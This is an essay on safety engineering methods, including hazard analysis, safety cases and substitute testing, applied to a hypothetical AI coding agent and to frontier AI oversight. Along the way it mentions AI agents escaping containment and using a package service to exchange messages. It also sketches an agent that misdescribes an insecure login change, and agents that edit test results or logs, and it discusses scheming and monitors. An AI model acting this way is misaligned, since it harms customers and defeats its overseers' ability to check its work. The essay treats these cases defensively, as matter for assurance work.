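NASA's Mars Polar Lander is a standard example. It began its descent on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. It sent no data on the way down, so the cause of its loss isn't certain, but in March 2000 a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, identified the most probable one.

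The lander's legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the ground. Sensors in the legs were designed to detect contact with the surface so that the software could turn off the engines. Engineers knew that the jolt of unfolding could produce a brief false signal. The software stored this signal and, when it began to use the sensor data at 40 metres, treated it as a landing and cut the engines. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres a second instead of the planned 2.4.

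The legs, sensors and engines all worked. The mission's engineers had decided that the software should ignore false signals, but the requirement that reached the programmers didn't mention the ones caused by the legs unfolding. The software would therefore have passed any test against its written requirements, though it arguably didn't do what the engineers intended. A test of the complete landing sequence should have caught the problem, but when engineers ran one, the sensors had faulty wiring and the false signal didn't show up. They fixed the wiring and repeated the touchdown part of the test, but not the part where the legs unfold.

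The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that two properties make accidents like this inevitable in some systems. One is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see at the time. The other is *tight coupling*, which means that events follow one another too quickly for people to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Perrow also warned that every added safety device brings more parts and interactions.

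A coding agent's deployment has both properties. Nobody at OpenAI planned for a package service to become a message board, and an agent can act on a mistake within seconds.

Perrow's argument has weaknesses, though. He gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, so it is hard to say which systems cannot be made safe. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, pointed out in 2001 that the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident. Operators there had misread the situation in the same way, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. If that is right, better communication could have prevented the accident Perrow used as his main example. Loosening the coupling is also easier for software than for a reactor. The software company could hold every release for a day to give people time to notice a problem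 before customers receive it.

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with 27 versions of one program, is more optimistic than Perrow. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. A *controller* can be a person, a program or an organisation. It gives commands to whatever it controls, receives feedback, and relies on a *process model*, its picture of the current state. Accidents happen when the controllers together fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because a process model is wrong, as when the lander's software recorded a landing that hadn't happened. Leveson developed a method that engineers can use to look for such mismatches before an accident.

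### A hazard analysis of the coding agent

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), into four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause each one.

For the coding agent, the first step could produce this list:

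| Loss | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Released code harms customers | Customers can install a program that no competent person has understood | Someone must understand every program before customers can install it |
| Somebody misuses the company's credentials | The agent can use a credential for a purpose that nobody approved | Every use of a credential must match an approved purpose |
| An outsider's computer suffers damage | The agent's programs can reach outside systems that the task doesn't need | The agent's programs may reach only what the task needs |

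None of the hazards mentions a broken component. Each is a state of the whole deployment, and could arise while everything works as designed.

The second step is a map of who controls what, and on the basis of what information:

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Operators and reviewers | Set staffing, targets and release policy | Number of releases, incident reports |
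| Operators | The agent | Start it, stop it, grant access | Alarms and logs from the monitor |
| Reviewers | Releases | Sign or reject | The agent's description, the changed code, test results |
| Agent | Source code and sandbox | Edit files, run commands, propose releases | Tickets, error messages, test results |
| Release gate | The service that customers download from | Publish or refuse | Signatures, comparison of two separate builds |

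The map shows that the agent writes the description its reviewers read, and often the tests too, even though those reviewers are supposed to control what it releases.

In the third step, analysts go through the commands and ask how each could be unsafe. STPA recognises four ways:

| Type | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| A controller doesn't give a command that safety requires | An operator doesn't stop the agent when it starts probing the package service |
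| A controller gives a command that creates a hazard | A reviewer signs a program that contains an unprotected login |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The gate publishes a release before the second build is ready for comparison |
| A command lasts too long or stops too soon | An operator opens a network connection for one download and it stays open for the rest of the task |

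The fourth step is to work out why a controller, such as the reviewer, would do such a thing. In one scenario, a customer files a ticket requesting a way for the support team to log in remotely. The agent adds one and describes it as a small fix for internal use. The code relies on a library that accepts logins from any address by default, and the agent doesn't change that setting. The agent's tests pass because they only check that the support team can get in. The reviewer has 60 changes to check in an eight-hour day, or eight minutes for each. The code matches the description, so the reviewer signs, the gate finds a valid signature and customers receive a program that lets strangers log in.

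In this scenario, the reviewer's process model was wrong because almost all the feedback behind it came from the agent. Nobody was malicious and no component failed, so more testing of the gate would not have helped.

The company can turn the scenario into a requirement that, when a change affects logins, credentials or publishing, the gate must refuse the release until a second person has tried the finished program from outside the company's network and signed the result. This gives a person evidence that didn't come from the agent. The hardened gate can reliably enforce the new requirement, since checking for a second signature is as easy as checking for the first.

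The requirement raises the question of how the gate detects that a change affects logins. If it relies on the names of the edited files, the agent could add a login in another file, so the analysts have to go through the scenario again with that possibility in mind. The managers also need a requirement because their decisions led to the 60 changes a day. It could perhaps limit how many sensitive changes one person may review in a day. An analysis that started from a list of software components and their faults would probably have missed the managers' role.

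### What STPA has found in frontier AI

Researchers have only recently begun to apply STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied it to a scenario from a safety argument sketched by Korbak and colleagues, in which an AI agent works inside an AI company and might try to leak sensitive information. He listed unsafe control actions and worked out possible causes for some of them. He found that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. He recommends using it alongside capability tests and emergency procedures, or to check what they cover.

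In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tried the method on three kinds of machine learning system, including one with a generative model. The main concepts and steps carried over with a few adaptations, even though a model's inner workings are opaque and its abilities uncertain. They also identified hazards that build up from several small issues in different places.

Both results are encouraging, but they show only that analysts can carry out the method and get a longer list of possible causes. Neither study shows that deployments analysed this way have fewer accidents, which would be very difficult to show. The longer list may also be incomplete. Two teams could draw different control structures for the same coding agent, and a team that left the package service out of its diagram would find no problems with that service.

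### From hazards to a safety case

A hazard analysis identifies the conditions that must hold for the deployment to be safe. A *safety case* is the argument that those conditions are met, for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and aviation, railways, healthcare and other fields have since adopted them.

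Many safety cases consist of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the gate refuses unsigned programs". Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims together support a larger one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as a rule that connects what we know to what we want to show.

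Suppose the company wants to claim that, for the next 90 days and with the present model, tools and permissions, the coding agent will give customers harmful code at a rate of no more than once in ten years. A fragment of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The gate refuses every program without a valid signature | A proof about its code and three million tests | Very little, if the machine it runs on is sound |
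| Programs reach customers only through the gate | A search for other routes, and attempts to publish without the gate | Routes that nobody found or that a later change opens |
| Reviewers sign only harmless programs | They caught 45 of 50 back doors that the company planted as a test | Back doors unlike the planted ones |
| The company withdraws a harmful release before it does serious damage | Practice withdrawals | Back doors that stay inactive for months |
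| All this remains true for 90 days | A list of changes that invalidate the case | Changes by suppliers that nobody announces |

The first row contains the evidence about the hardened component, which is by far the strongest in the table. Together with the second row, it supports the conclusion that every released program has a signature, but it does not show whether the signed program is harmless.

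The gate can contribute little to that, as the numbers in the third row show. If reviewers miss 10% of back doors, as in the test, the company can stay within its limit only if the agent proposes no more than one harmful change a year. The test was small, with reviewers catching 45 of 50 back doors, so at 95% confidence the true miss rate could be as high as 20%. That would reduce the allowance to one harmful proposal every two years. Making the gate stronger changes neither the miss rate nor the allowance. The company would have to improve the reviews, find grounds for believing that harmful proposals are very rare, or rely on withdrawing bad releases in time. With an attacker sending tickets, it has no good basis for estimating how often the agent will propose something harmful.

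### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to assure the use of AI rather than the AI itself. They developed a stricter form of safety case called *Assurance 2.0*. It aims for *indefeasible* confidence, meaning the people responsible have looked for reasons to doubt the case and know of none that would change the decision.

They examine a case from three sides. In the positive view, they check that the argument is logically valid and rests on good evidence. In the negative view, they search for *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. For the gate, one defeater is that the proof covers the source code while the machine runs a compiled version. The company can answer it by verifying the compiled version too, or it could accept the doubt and record it. In the third view, they consider whether all such leftover doubts are tolerable together.

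Evidence should also distinguish between a claim and its opposite. One way to measure this is to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

weight = P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)

One careful outside review can be stronger evidence that a program is harmless than many passes on the agent's own tests. Suppose a harmless program passes those tests 98% of the time and one with a back door passes 96% of the time. The weight of a pass is 0.98/0.96, or about 1.02, so it barely changes the odds of a back door. A careful outside reviewer might approve 95% of harmless programs and 10% of those with back doors, which gives an approval a weight of 9.5. If the odds of a back door were one in 1,000 before the review, an approval would reduce them to about one in 9,500.

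In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) work through a case that closely resembles the coding agent. They imagine a firm, RobotCorp, that makes robots that work alongside people and wants a frontier AI agent to write code for its products. They consider harm from *scheming*, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend.

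RobotCorp is a customer, so it knows little about how the developer built and tested the model. It would benefit from a *component safety case*, an argument about the model that RobotCorp could build into its own safety case. Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers don't currently make these available. As a possible substitute, they used a published argument by Google DeepMind, which relied on tests of whether its models had the abilities needed for scheming. Such an argument covers only the model, not what the agent could do to RobotCorp's products, and it would lapse when the developer releases a more capable model.

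The rest of the case had to come from RobotCorp's own oversight of the code. Barrett and colleagues withdrew a justification they had inherited for this part. They also had to address three challenges about timing: how long the firm would take to respond after detecting a problem, how much more capable the agent might become while the case was in force, and what to do about code already in customers' robots, a problem that stopping the agent does not solve.

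Barrett and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether the people who approve a deployment understand it. Developers are under pressure to move fast, and AI can now write a safety case that looks coherent without anybody having thought it through. They want the decision-maker to write a short statement claiming to understand the decision, how it was framed, the system in its setting, and the safety argument. For each, the decision-maker should be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. In the statement, the decision-maker must also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

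They also look for *felicitous falsehoods*, simplifications that are false but may be true enough for the decision at hand. For example, the coding agent's safety case might assume the network doesn't change between weekly scans. That is probably good enough for a team that rarely changes its network, but clearly not if agents can change settings themselves.

Barrett and colleagues found that this kind of scrutiny changed the system's design and even the decision, as well as the document. Their evidence is thin, because they played the roles themselves, one of them had devised the underlying framework, and nobody took the tests of understanding they wrote. They also found that an attack on the assurance process can itself be a route to harm, which applies directly to the coding agent. If an agent can edit test results or logs, it can weaken every claim that depends on them.

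### Safety cases at the frontier

Several AI developers have adopted the term "safety case", but engineers from older industries don't always recognise the developers' arguments as safety cases. Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, object mainly to the timing. In aviation or nuclear power, work on the case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Many of the published arguments about frontier AI appear only at deployment, when the developer reports that testers have found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. Tests such as firing birds into an engine are only one step in the argument.

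Feakins and colleagues also criticise the structure of the arguments. In one published template, a claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack is linked directly to evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. They also oppose splitting a safety case into separate cases for stages such as the initial training of the model, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They say that frontier developers who borrow only the name "safety case" can't justify the approach by its record in other industries.

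This last point seems right, but the criticism of timing may apply more to model developers than to their customers. A software company can't change how the model was trained, but it can begin its own case early, when it decides what access the agent will have.

OpenAI moved towards what Feakins and colleagues recommend after its agents escaped for a second time. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new abilities keep emerging.

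The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practice and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the technical measures:

- People and AI agents check the training data, and the automatic graders penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks.
- Developers track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which this blocks further progress.
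- Graders don't see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its reasoning.
- Partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox and every service that the model could touch during training.
- Records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can overwrite.

The fourth measure would have directed attention to the package service, and the fifth protects the evidence from the agent. The operating guidelines are closer to what Assurance 2.0 calls a negative view. According to thezvi's summary in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, they include written dissents describing how a run could go wrong, approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and an account of the remaining risk. Thezvi calls the list good, but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and worries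 about safety by enumeration. This is a fair objection to any checklist, because a list of good measures becomes an argument only when someone explains why the measures are enough together.

The guidelines also have a gap that mirrors the one Feakins and colleagues complained about, because they apply to reinforcement learning and not to internal or public deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider process, with one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. At each stage, the company judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls once a model has wider access. This is whole-system reasoning, although outsiders can't yet judge the arguments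 behind individual decisions.

The research available to support such arguments is uneven. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, screened 4,767 publications and classified the 262 that dealt with validating AI agents or similar systems. The largest group, 105 papers or 40%, was mainly about how agents behave. Only 14, about 5%, concentrated on whether a system stays valid over time, for example as its memory fills up or its model changes. The last row of the coding agent's safety case covers this question, so the company will find the least research to support that row.

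The study counts papers without assessing their quality, and fourteen good papers could be worth more than a hundred weak ones. One person did the screening, and the search covered only work published by March 2026, before the containment failures. But the imbalance is large, and it fits the complaint that most evidence about AI agents describes a single point in time.

Mirto and colleagues also explain why component tests aren't enough to test an agent. One reason is that failures often arise from the way planning, memory, tools and people work together. Another is that goals such as "use tools safely" are too vague to test like the output of an ordinary function. They still consider component testing necessary.

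### Where does the system end?

The most obvious objection to assuring the whole deployment is that nobody can say where it ends. The coding agent depends on a model supplier, a cloud company, thousands of software packages and the people who maintain them, and each of these depends on others. Lee and colleagues note that traditional safety cases rely on well-specified boundaries and stable designs, whereas the supplier of a language model may change it without the customer's knowledge. Even a careful safety case could then be out of date without the company realizing it.

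A company can limit its analysis to what it can control, and write down an assumption for everything else and a way to notice if that assumption fails. For the model, the assumption might be that the supplier serves the same version as last week. The company can insist on a fixed version in its contract, or run a set of test tasks every morning and stop the agent if the results change. To check the assumption that the network blocks forbidden addresses, it might try to reach one from the sandbox and from every service the sandbox can reach.

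This turns an endless analysis into a finite list, but the list contains only dependencies somebody thought of, and few people would have listed a package service as a way for agents to exchange messages. So the objection still has some force, and a good case should have an expiry date and allow for surprises.

### Arguments written to fit the conclusion

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe, a danger that had existed in the design for decades. BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier, and its purpose was to find such dangers.

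The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated, and his *Nimrod Review* (2009) severely criticised how the safety case was produced. Most of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but presented the job as complete. Neither the ministry's team nor QinetiQ, the independent adviser, stopped this.

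Feakins and colleagues call the general problem "paper safety". They see a version of it in an objection by Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He argued that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. The danger is probably greater in AI, because a company may have spent heavily on a model before anyone writes its safety case, and can have another model write the case.

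Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, have people who operate the system write them, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start from the conclusion that the system is safe. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. The new name probably wouldn't have changed much. It is more useful to give someone the job of refuting the argument, with enough time to do it and the authority to delay the deployment. The company can also state in advance which results would make it refuse a release, since the safety case isn't affecting the decision if no possible result would.

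Without a written argument, managers would still have reasons for deciding to release the agent, but nobody could check those reasons. Haddon-Cave could show what had gone wrong with the Nimrod partly because he had a document to examine.

### An answer without a number

STPA produces scenarios and requirements, and a safety case produces a judgement. Neither usually includes an estimate of how likely an accident is. A manager choosing between two agents, or a regulator setting a limit, might well prefer a probability.

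Parts of a case can produce numbers, as the reviewers' test did. The company can also add up its doubts. If it puts the chances that its five claims are wrong at 1%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 31%, however the claims are related. But these percentages are judgements. They describe confidence in the argument, not how often harmful releases happen, because a claim can be wrong for a long time before it matters.

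Numbers that look more solid, such as Sandia's one in a million, often rest partly on judgement too. With a structured argument, readers can at least see where judgement was used. The objection is still partly right, because without a common scale, two companies can both call their deployments acceptably safe and mean very different things.

### What outside assessors add

QinetiQ's failure over the Nimrod shows that an independent adviser is useful only if it is willing to object. But outsiders with access and freedom can find problems that insiders have stopped looking for. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The team first thought that the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an attack that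 hijacks the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Testing each part separately would probably have led to the conclusion that the flaws were useless.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations whose staff will work with its internal systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can get access to partly trained models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the engineers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs. The terms differ considerably:

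| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run, and a second assessment of monitors awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for 2027 |
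| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's part is structured like a small safety case. Apollo will assess four claims, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without being detected, finding no attempts in tests or internal use would be weak evidence that it had never tried.

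Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of tests for behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating). The review checks the evidence rather than the model. If the tests miss important behaviour, every claim that relies on them is weaker.

Critics have focused on access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may talk to and can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI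 formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are meaningful, but they work only if assessors know what to ask for.

Time is another limit, though four months is a great improvement on the six days that the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had on site. With so little time and so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than those of human researchers.

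The scope of the assessments may matter more than either. As announced, the four assessments cover models, tests and monitors. None is mainly about the sandbox or the network, where the July escape happened, and thezvi notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. An outsider who assessed the software company's coding agent on similar terms could report that the model behaves well and that the monitor catches most planted attacks, without ever learning that operators leave temporary network connections open or that reviewers have eight minutes for each change.

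## What replaces destructive and full-scale tests in other industries?

Even an assessor with complete access can't stage an event that would harm outsiders. Older industries have the same problem. Nobody will break the main cooling pipe of a working power reactor to test the emergency cooling, and an airline can't fly a wing that has been tested until it broke. Engineers in these industries use *substitute tests*, which replace the real condition with a simulation, a destroyed sample, a smaller copy or a deliberate fault. A substitute is informative only if there is a good reason to think its result carries over to the real event, and that reason differs between methods.

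### Simulation and partial experiments

The United States conducted about 1,000 nuclear weapons tests and has conducted none since 1992. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes what the weapons laboratories do instead. They simulate the explosion on computers and check the simulations against old test data and three kinds of partial experiment:

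- In hydrodynamic experiments, they subject a stand-in for plutonium to so much pressure and shock that it starts to flow like a liquid.
- In subcritical experiments, they compress real plutonium with explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.
- In high-energy-density experiments, they briefly recreate the temperatures and pressures of a working weapon in a laboratory.

Simulation has to combine these pieces. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) explains that the stages of the explosion are so fast and so closely linked that some parts can't be tested outside a nuclear explosion. Only a few of the old tests were designed to measure the uncertainty about a particular part, so they help less than one would expect from their number.

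Plutonium at a given pressure and temperature behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a warhead, so experiments can check the equations piece by piece, and a computer can then apply them to the whole weapon.

Since 2001 the laboratories have summarised their confidence with a method called *quantification of margins and uncertainties* (QMU). Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) explain it with a petrol engine in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*. A spark needs a minimum energy to ignite the fuel. A slightly weaker spark makes almost no difference well above that threshold, but near it a small loss of energy can stop the engine, so they call this region a "cliff". They call ignition a "gate", because all that matters is whether the engine gets through it. A weapon must get through a series of gates. For example, its first stage must release enough energy to drive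 the second.

For each gate, the margin M is the distance between the expected value and the threshold, and U is the uncertainty in that distance. Raboin (2013), in *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship*, gives an example with an expected value of 8, a threshold of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for each:

M/U = (8 − 3) / √(1² + 1²) = 5/1.41 = 3.54

Raboin treats a ratio above 3 as high confidence and one below 2 as lower confidence. If both quantities follow normal distributions, a ratio of 3.54 means about a one in 5,000 chance of missing the threshold. But the ratio is of little use unless we know the shape of the distribution. For a Lorentzian curve with a half-width of 1.41, which has much longer tails, the chance would be about 9%. Eardley and colleagues remark that people ordinarily describe a long tail as the chance that something is "broken".

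The ratio also depends on how the laboratory calculates U. National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a review of the method, adds the two uncertainties where Raboin takes the root of their squares, and notes that the laboratories had not agreed whether U should mean one standard deviation or two. For Raboin's example, that gives four possible answers:

| How U is calculated | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|
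| Root of squares, one standard deviation | 1.41 | 3.54 |
| Simple sum, one standard deviation | 2 | 2.5 |
| Root of squares, two standard deviations | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| Simple sum, two standard deviations | 4 | 1.25 |

The same weapon could therefore get a ratio in Raboin's high range or his low one. In 2006, GAO found that the two laboratories that design the explosive package combined uncertainties in different ways. Officials at one of them, Lawrence Livermore, said their own method had limited scientific support.

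Estimating the uncertainty would be harder than agreeing on a formula. The National Academies found that the laboratories mostly did this by varying the inputs to their programs and measuring how much the outputs changed. This reveals little about errors in the programs themselves, such as missing physics or a calculation too coarse to be accurate. The programs also contain four adjustable "knobs" where nobody fully understands the physics. The laboratories set these to match past tests, so a program could match the old results for the wrong reasons.

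The review's most fundamental criticism is about extrapolation. A model's error can be measured only by comparing the model with experiments, and it isn't clear how to judge whether a new case is close enough to the experiments already done, so experts have to decide. The reviewers still considered QMU a sound and valuable framework, and a poor estimate of U may not matter much for a weapon with a large margin. It matters more for the W88 warhead, whose designers accepted a small margin in the first stage to get a high yield for its weight, according to the National Academies.

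Nuclear weapons also provide an example of a misleading calculation. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. They had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the bomb, would contribute almost nothing, but it produced extra fusion fuel. A faster computer would not have corrected the prediction, because the calculation left out that reaction.

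A simulation can be wrong even when the physics is familiar. In August 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A oil platform sank in a Norwegian fjord during a controlled test of its ballast system. The designers' computer model had divided some of the walls too coarsely and underestimated the shear stress in them by 47%. A more careful calculation after the accident predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, and the base had actually failed at 65 metres.

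Nobody has reported an error on that scale in the stockpile programs, but the moratorium rules out full explosions, the experiments most likely to expose one. American officials seem content with the substitute. According to Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026), a State Department official told a Senate panel in March that the administration was still assessing how to carry out President Trump's order to test "on an equal basis" with other countries. Salem (2026), in *Wright*, reports that in May the energy secretary, Chris Wright, saw no need for explosive tests, though he acknowledged that the president could order them.

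### Destroying one copy

Unlike the weapons laboratories, an aircraft maker can test its actual product until it breaks. American and European rules require an airliner's structure to carry 1.5 times its *limit load*, the greatest load that engineers expect in service, for at least three seconds. To demonstrate this, engineers put a complete airframe in a rig and bend the wings upwards with hydraulic jacks.

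In February 2006, an Airbus A380 wing broke in a destructive test in Toulouse at about 1.45 times the limit load, roughly 3% short of the required 1.5. Airbus didn't build and break another wing. It used its existing computer model of the structure, along with the test's data on where and at what load the wing failed, to design local reinforcements weighing about 30 kilograms and to argue that the strengthened wing would reach 1.5. Regulators accepted the argument and certified the aircraft that December.

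Engineers never broke a wing of the type that carries passengers, so the final step was a simulation, with the usual weaknesses. But the simulation had to cover a gap of only 3%, and engineers had just tested the model on almost the same wing under almost the same load. Its prediction is far easier to trust than one about a weapon whose last full test was decades ago.

Breaking one wing is informative because engineers have separate evidence about how much strength varies between copies. Without that evidence, the counting rules for rare failures apply, and one success shows almost nothing. Suppose the tested wing breaks at exactly 1.5 times the limit load, and strength varies normally from wing to wing with a standard deviation of 5%, or 0.075 times the limit load. The difference between two wings then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.075 ≈ 0.106. For another wing to break at the limit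 load, it would have to be weaker than the tested one by 0.5, or 4.7 standard deviations. The chance of that is about one in a million, but it would be about one in 100 if strength varied by 10% instead of 5%.

So most of the confidence comes from knowing that the copies are alike. To make sure they are, aircraft makers put a lot of work into testing material samples, inspecting parts and controlling production. Raboin gives 5% to 7% as the usual variation in the strength of common structural steels. Under an American rule he describes, the design of any part whose failure alone would endanger the aircraft must assume a strength that 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence.

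The cabin section used to test the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in service, differed from those in the other aircraft. In 1953, the Comet's makers repeatedly pressurised and depressurised the section to find out how many flights the metal would survive before it cracked. It lasted more than 16,000 cycles. In January 1954, a Comet broke up near Elba after about 1,290 flights, and in April a second broke up near Naples after about 900.

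The engineers had already used the same section for strength tests, in which they raised the pressure to as much as twice its normal value. This stretched the metal at its most highly stressed points, such as the corners of the windows, and left it compressed once the pressure dropped. Cracks grow much more slowly in compressed metal, so the strength tests had made the section more resistant to cracking than any Comet that carried passengers.

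A destroyed sample also shows only what happens under the load that destroyed it. In 2012, European regulators ordered inspections of A380 wings after engineers found cracks in the brackets that join the ribs to the skin. Airbus traced the cracks to its choice of alloy and stresses from assembly. A single large upward pull on a new wing was unlikely to reveal a problem that developed over years of flying.

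### Shrinking the accident

The *loss-of-coolant* accident dominated the early debate on reactor safety. In such an accident, a large pipe breaks, the water that cools the core escapes as steam, and emergency pumps have to replace it before the fuel overheats. To study this, the US government built the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho, a working 50-megawatt reactor about a sixtieth of the size of a large commercial one. Its operators could open a valve to imitate a broken pipe.

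A small reactor is a good model of a large one only if certain ratios are the same in both, a condition engineers call *similarity*. For a loss of coolant, one important ratio is power to volume. Suppose a large reactor produces 3,000 megawatts and contains 300 cubic metres of water, while the model produces 50 megawatts and contains 5 cubic metres. Each cubic metre then receives 10 megawatts in both. If the pressure is also the same and the break has a sixtieth of the area, water escapes at a sixtieth of the rate. The model therefore empties in the same time as the large reactor, and its fuel should heat up on about the same schedule.

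A scale model can't match every ratio in the reactor at once. If the model has the same shape as the reactor but a sixtieth of the volume, every length is 3.9 times shorter (the cube root of 60). Area shrinks less than volume, so the model has 3.9 times as much hot metal wall for each litre of water, and the walls boil off a larger share of the emergency water than they would in a power plant. Engineers have to choose which ratios to preserve and then estimate how much the others distort the result.

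The first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core took place at LOFT in December 1978. In the early tests, water returned to the core sooner than the computer programs had predicted, and the fuel stayed well below the legal limit of 1,204 °C. Researchers later debated whether the temperature sensors on the outside of the fuel rods had helped cool the rods. In the last experiment, in July 1985, the operators deliberately let fuel overheat until part of it melted, which no one would do in a power plant.

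Engineers used these results to check the computer programs, then used the programs to calculate what would happen in a full-size plant, rather than simply multiplying the results by 60. They also ran matching experiments in facilities of several sizes, from about 1/700 to 1/48 of a plant. A program that is right at all these sizes is more believable at full size, because an error that grows with size should show up as a trend.

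An earlier and much smaller Idaho apparatus, Semiscale, had produced a misleading result. In tests in late 1970 and early 1971, steam rushing out of the broken pipe carried away about 90% of the emergency water before it reached the electrically heated core. If power reactors behaved the same way, their emergency cooling might fail. The finding contributed to long public hearings, at which the government and the manufacturers argued that the apparatus was too small to represent a real plant. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and no full-size experiment supported them at the time.

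There was no full-size test vessel until the 1980s, when the Upper Plenum Test Facility was built in Mannheim, Germany. It used steam supplied from outside in place of a nuclear core. Emergency water has to fall through a ring-shaped gap between the vessel wall and the core. In the full-size gap, most of the steam rose on the side near the broken pipe while water fell on the far side. Semiscale's vessel was too narrow for the steam and water to separate like this, so its tests overstated the loss of emergency water. The error was on the safe side, but engineers in 1971 couldn't have known that from Semiscale alone.

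### Breaking parts on purpose

*Fault injection* means causing a fault deliberately to see whether the rest of the system copes. It answers only part of the question. The total chance of an outage is roughly

P(outage) ≈ Σ P(fault i) × P(the system fails, given fault i)

Injecting a fault measures the second factor. The first must come from another source, and the sum omits any fault that nobody thought of.

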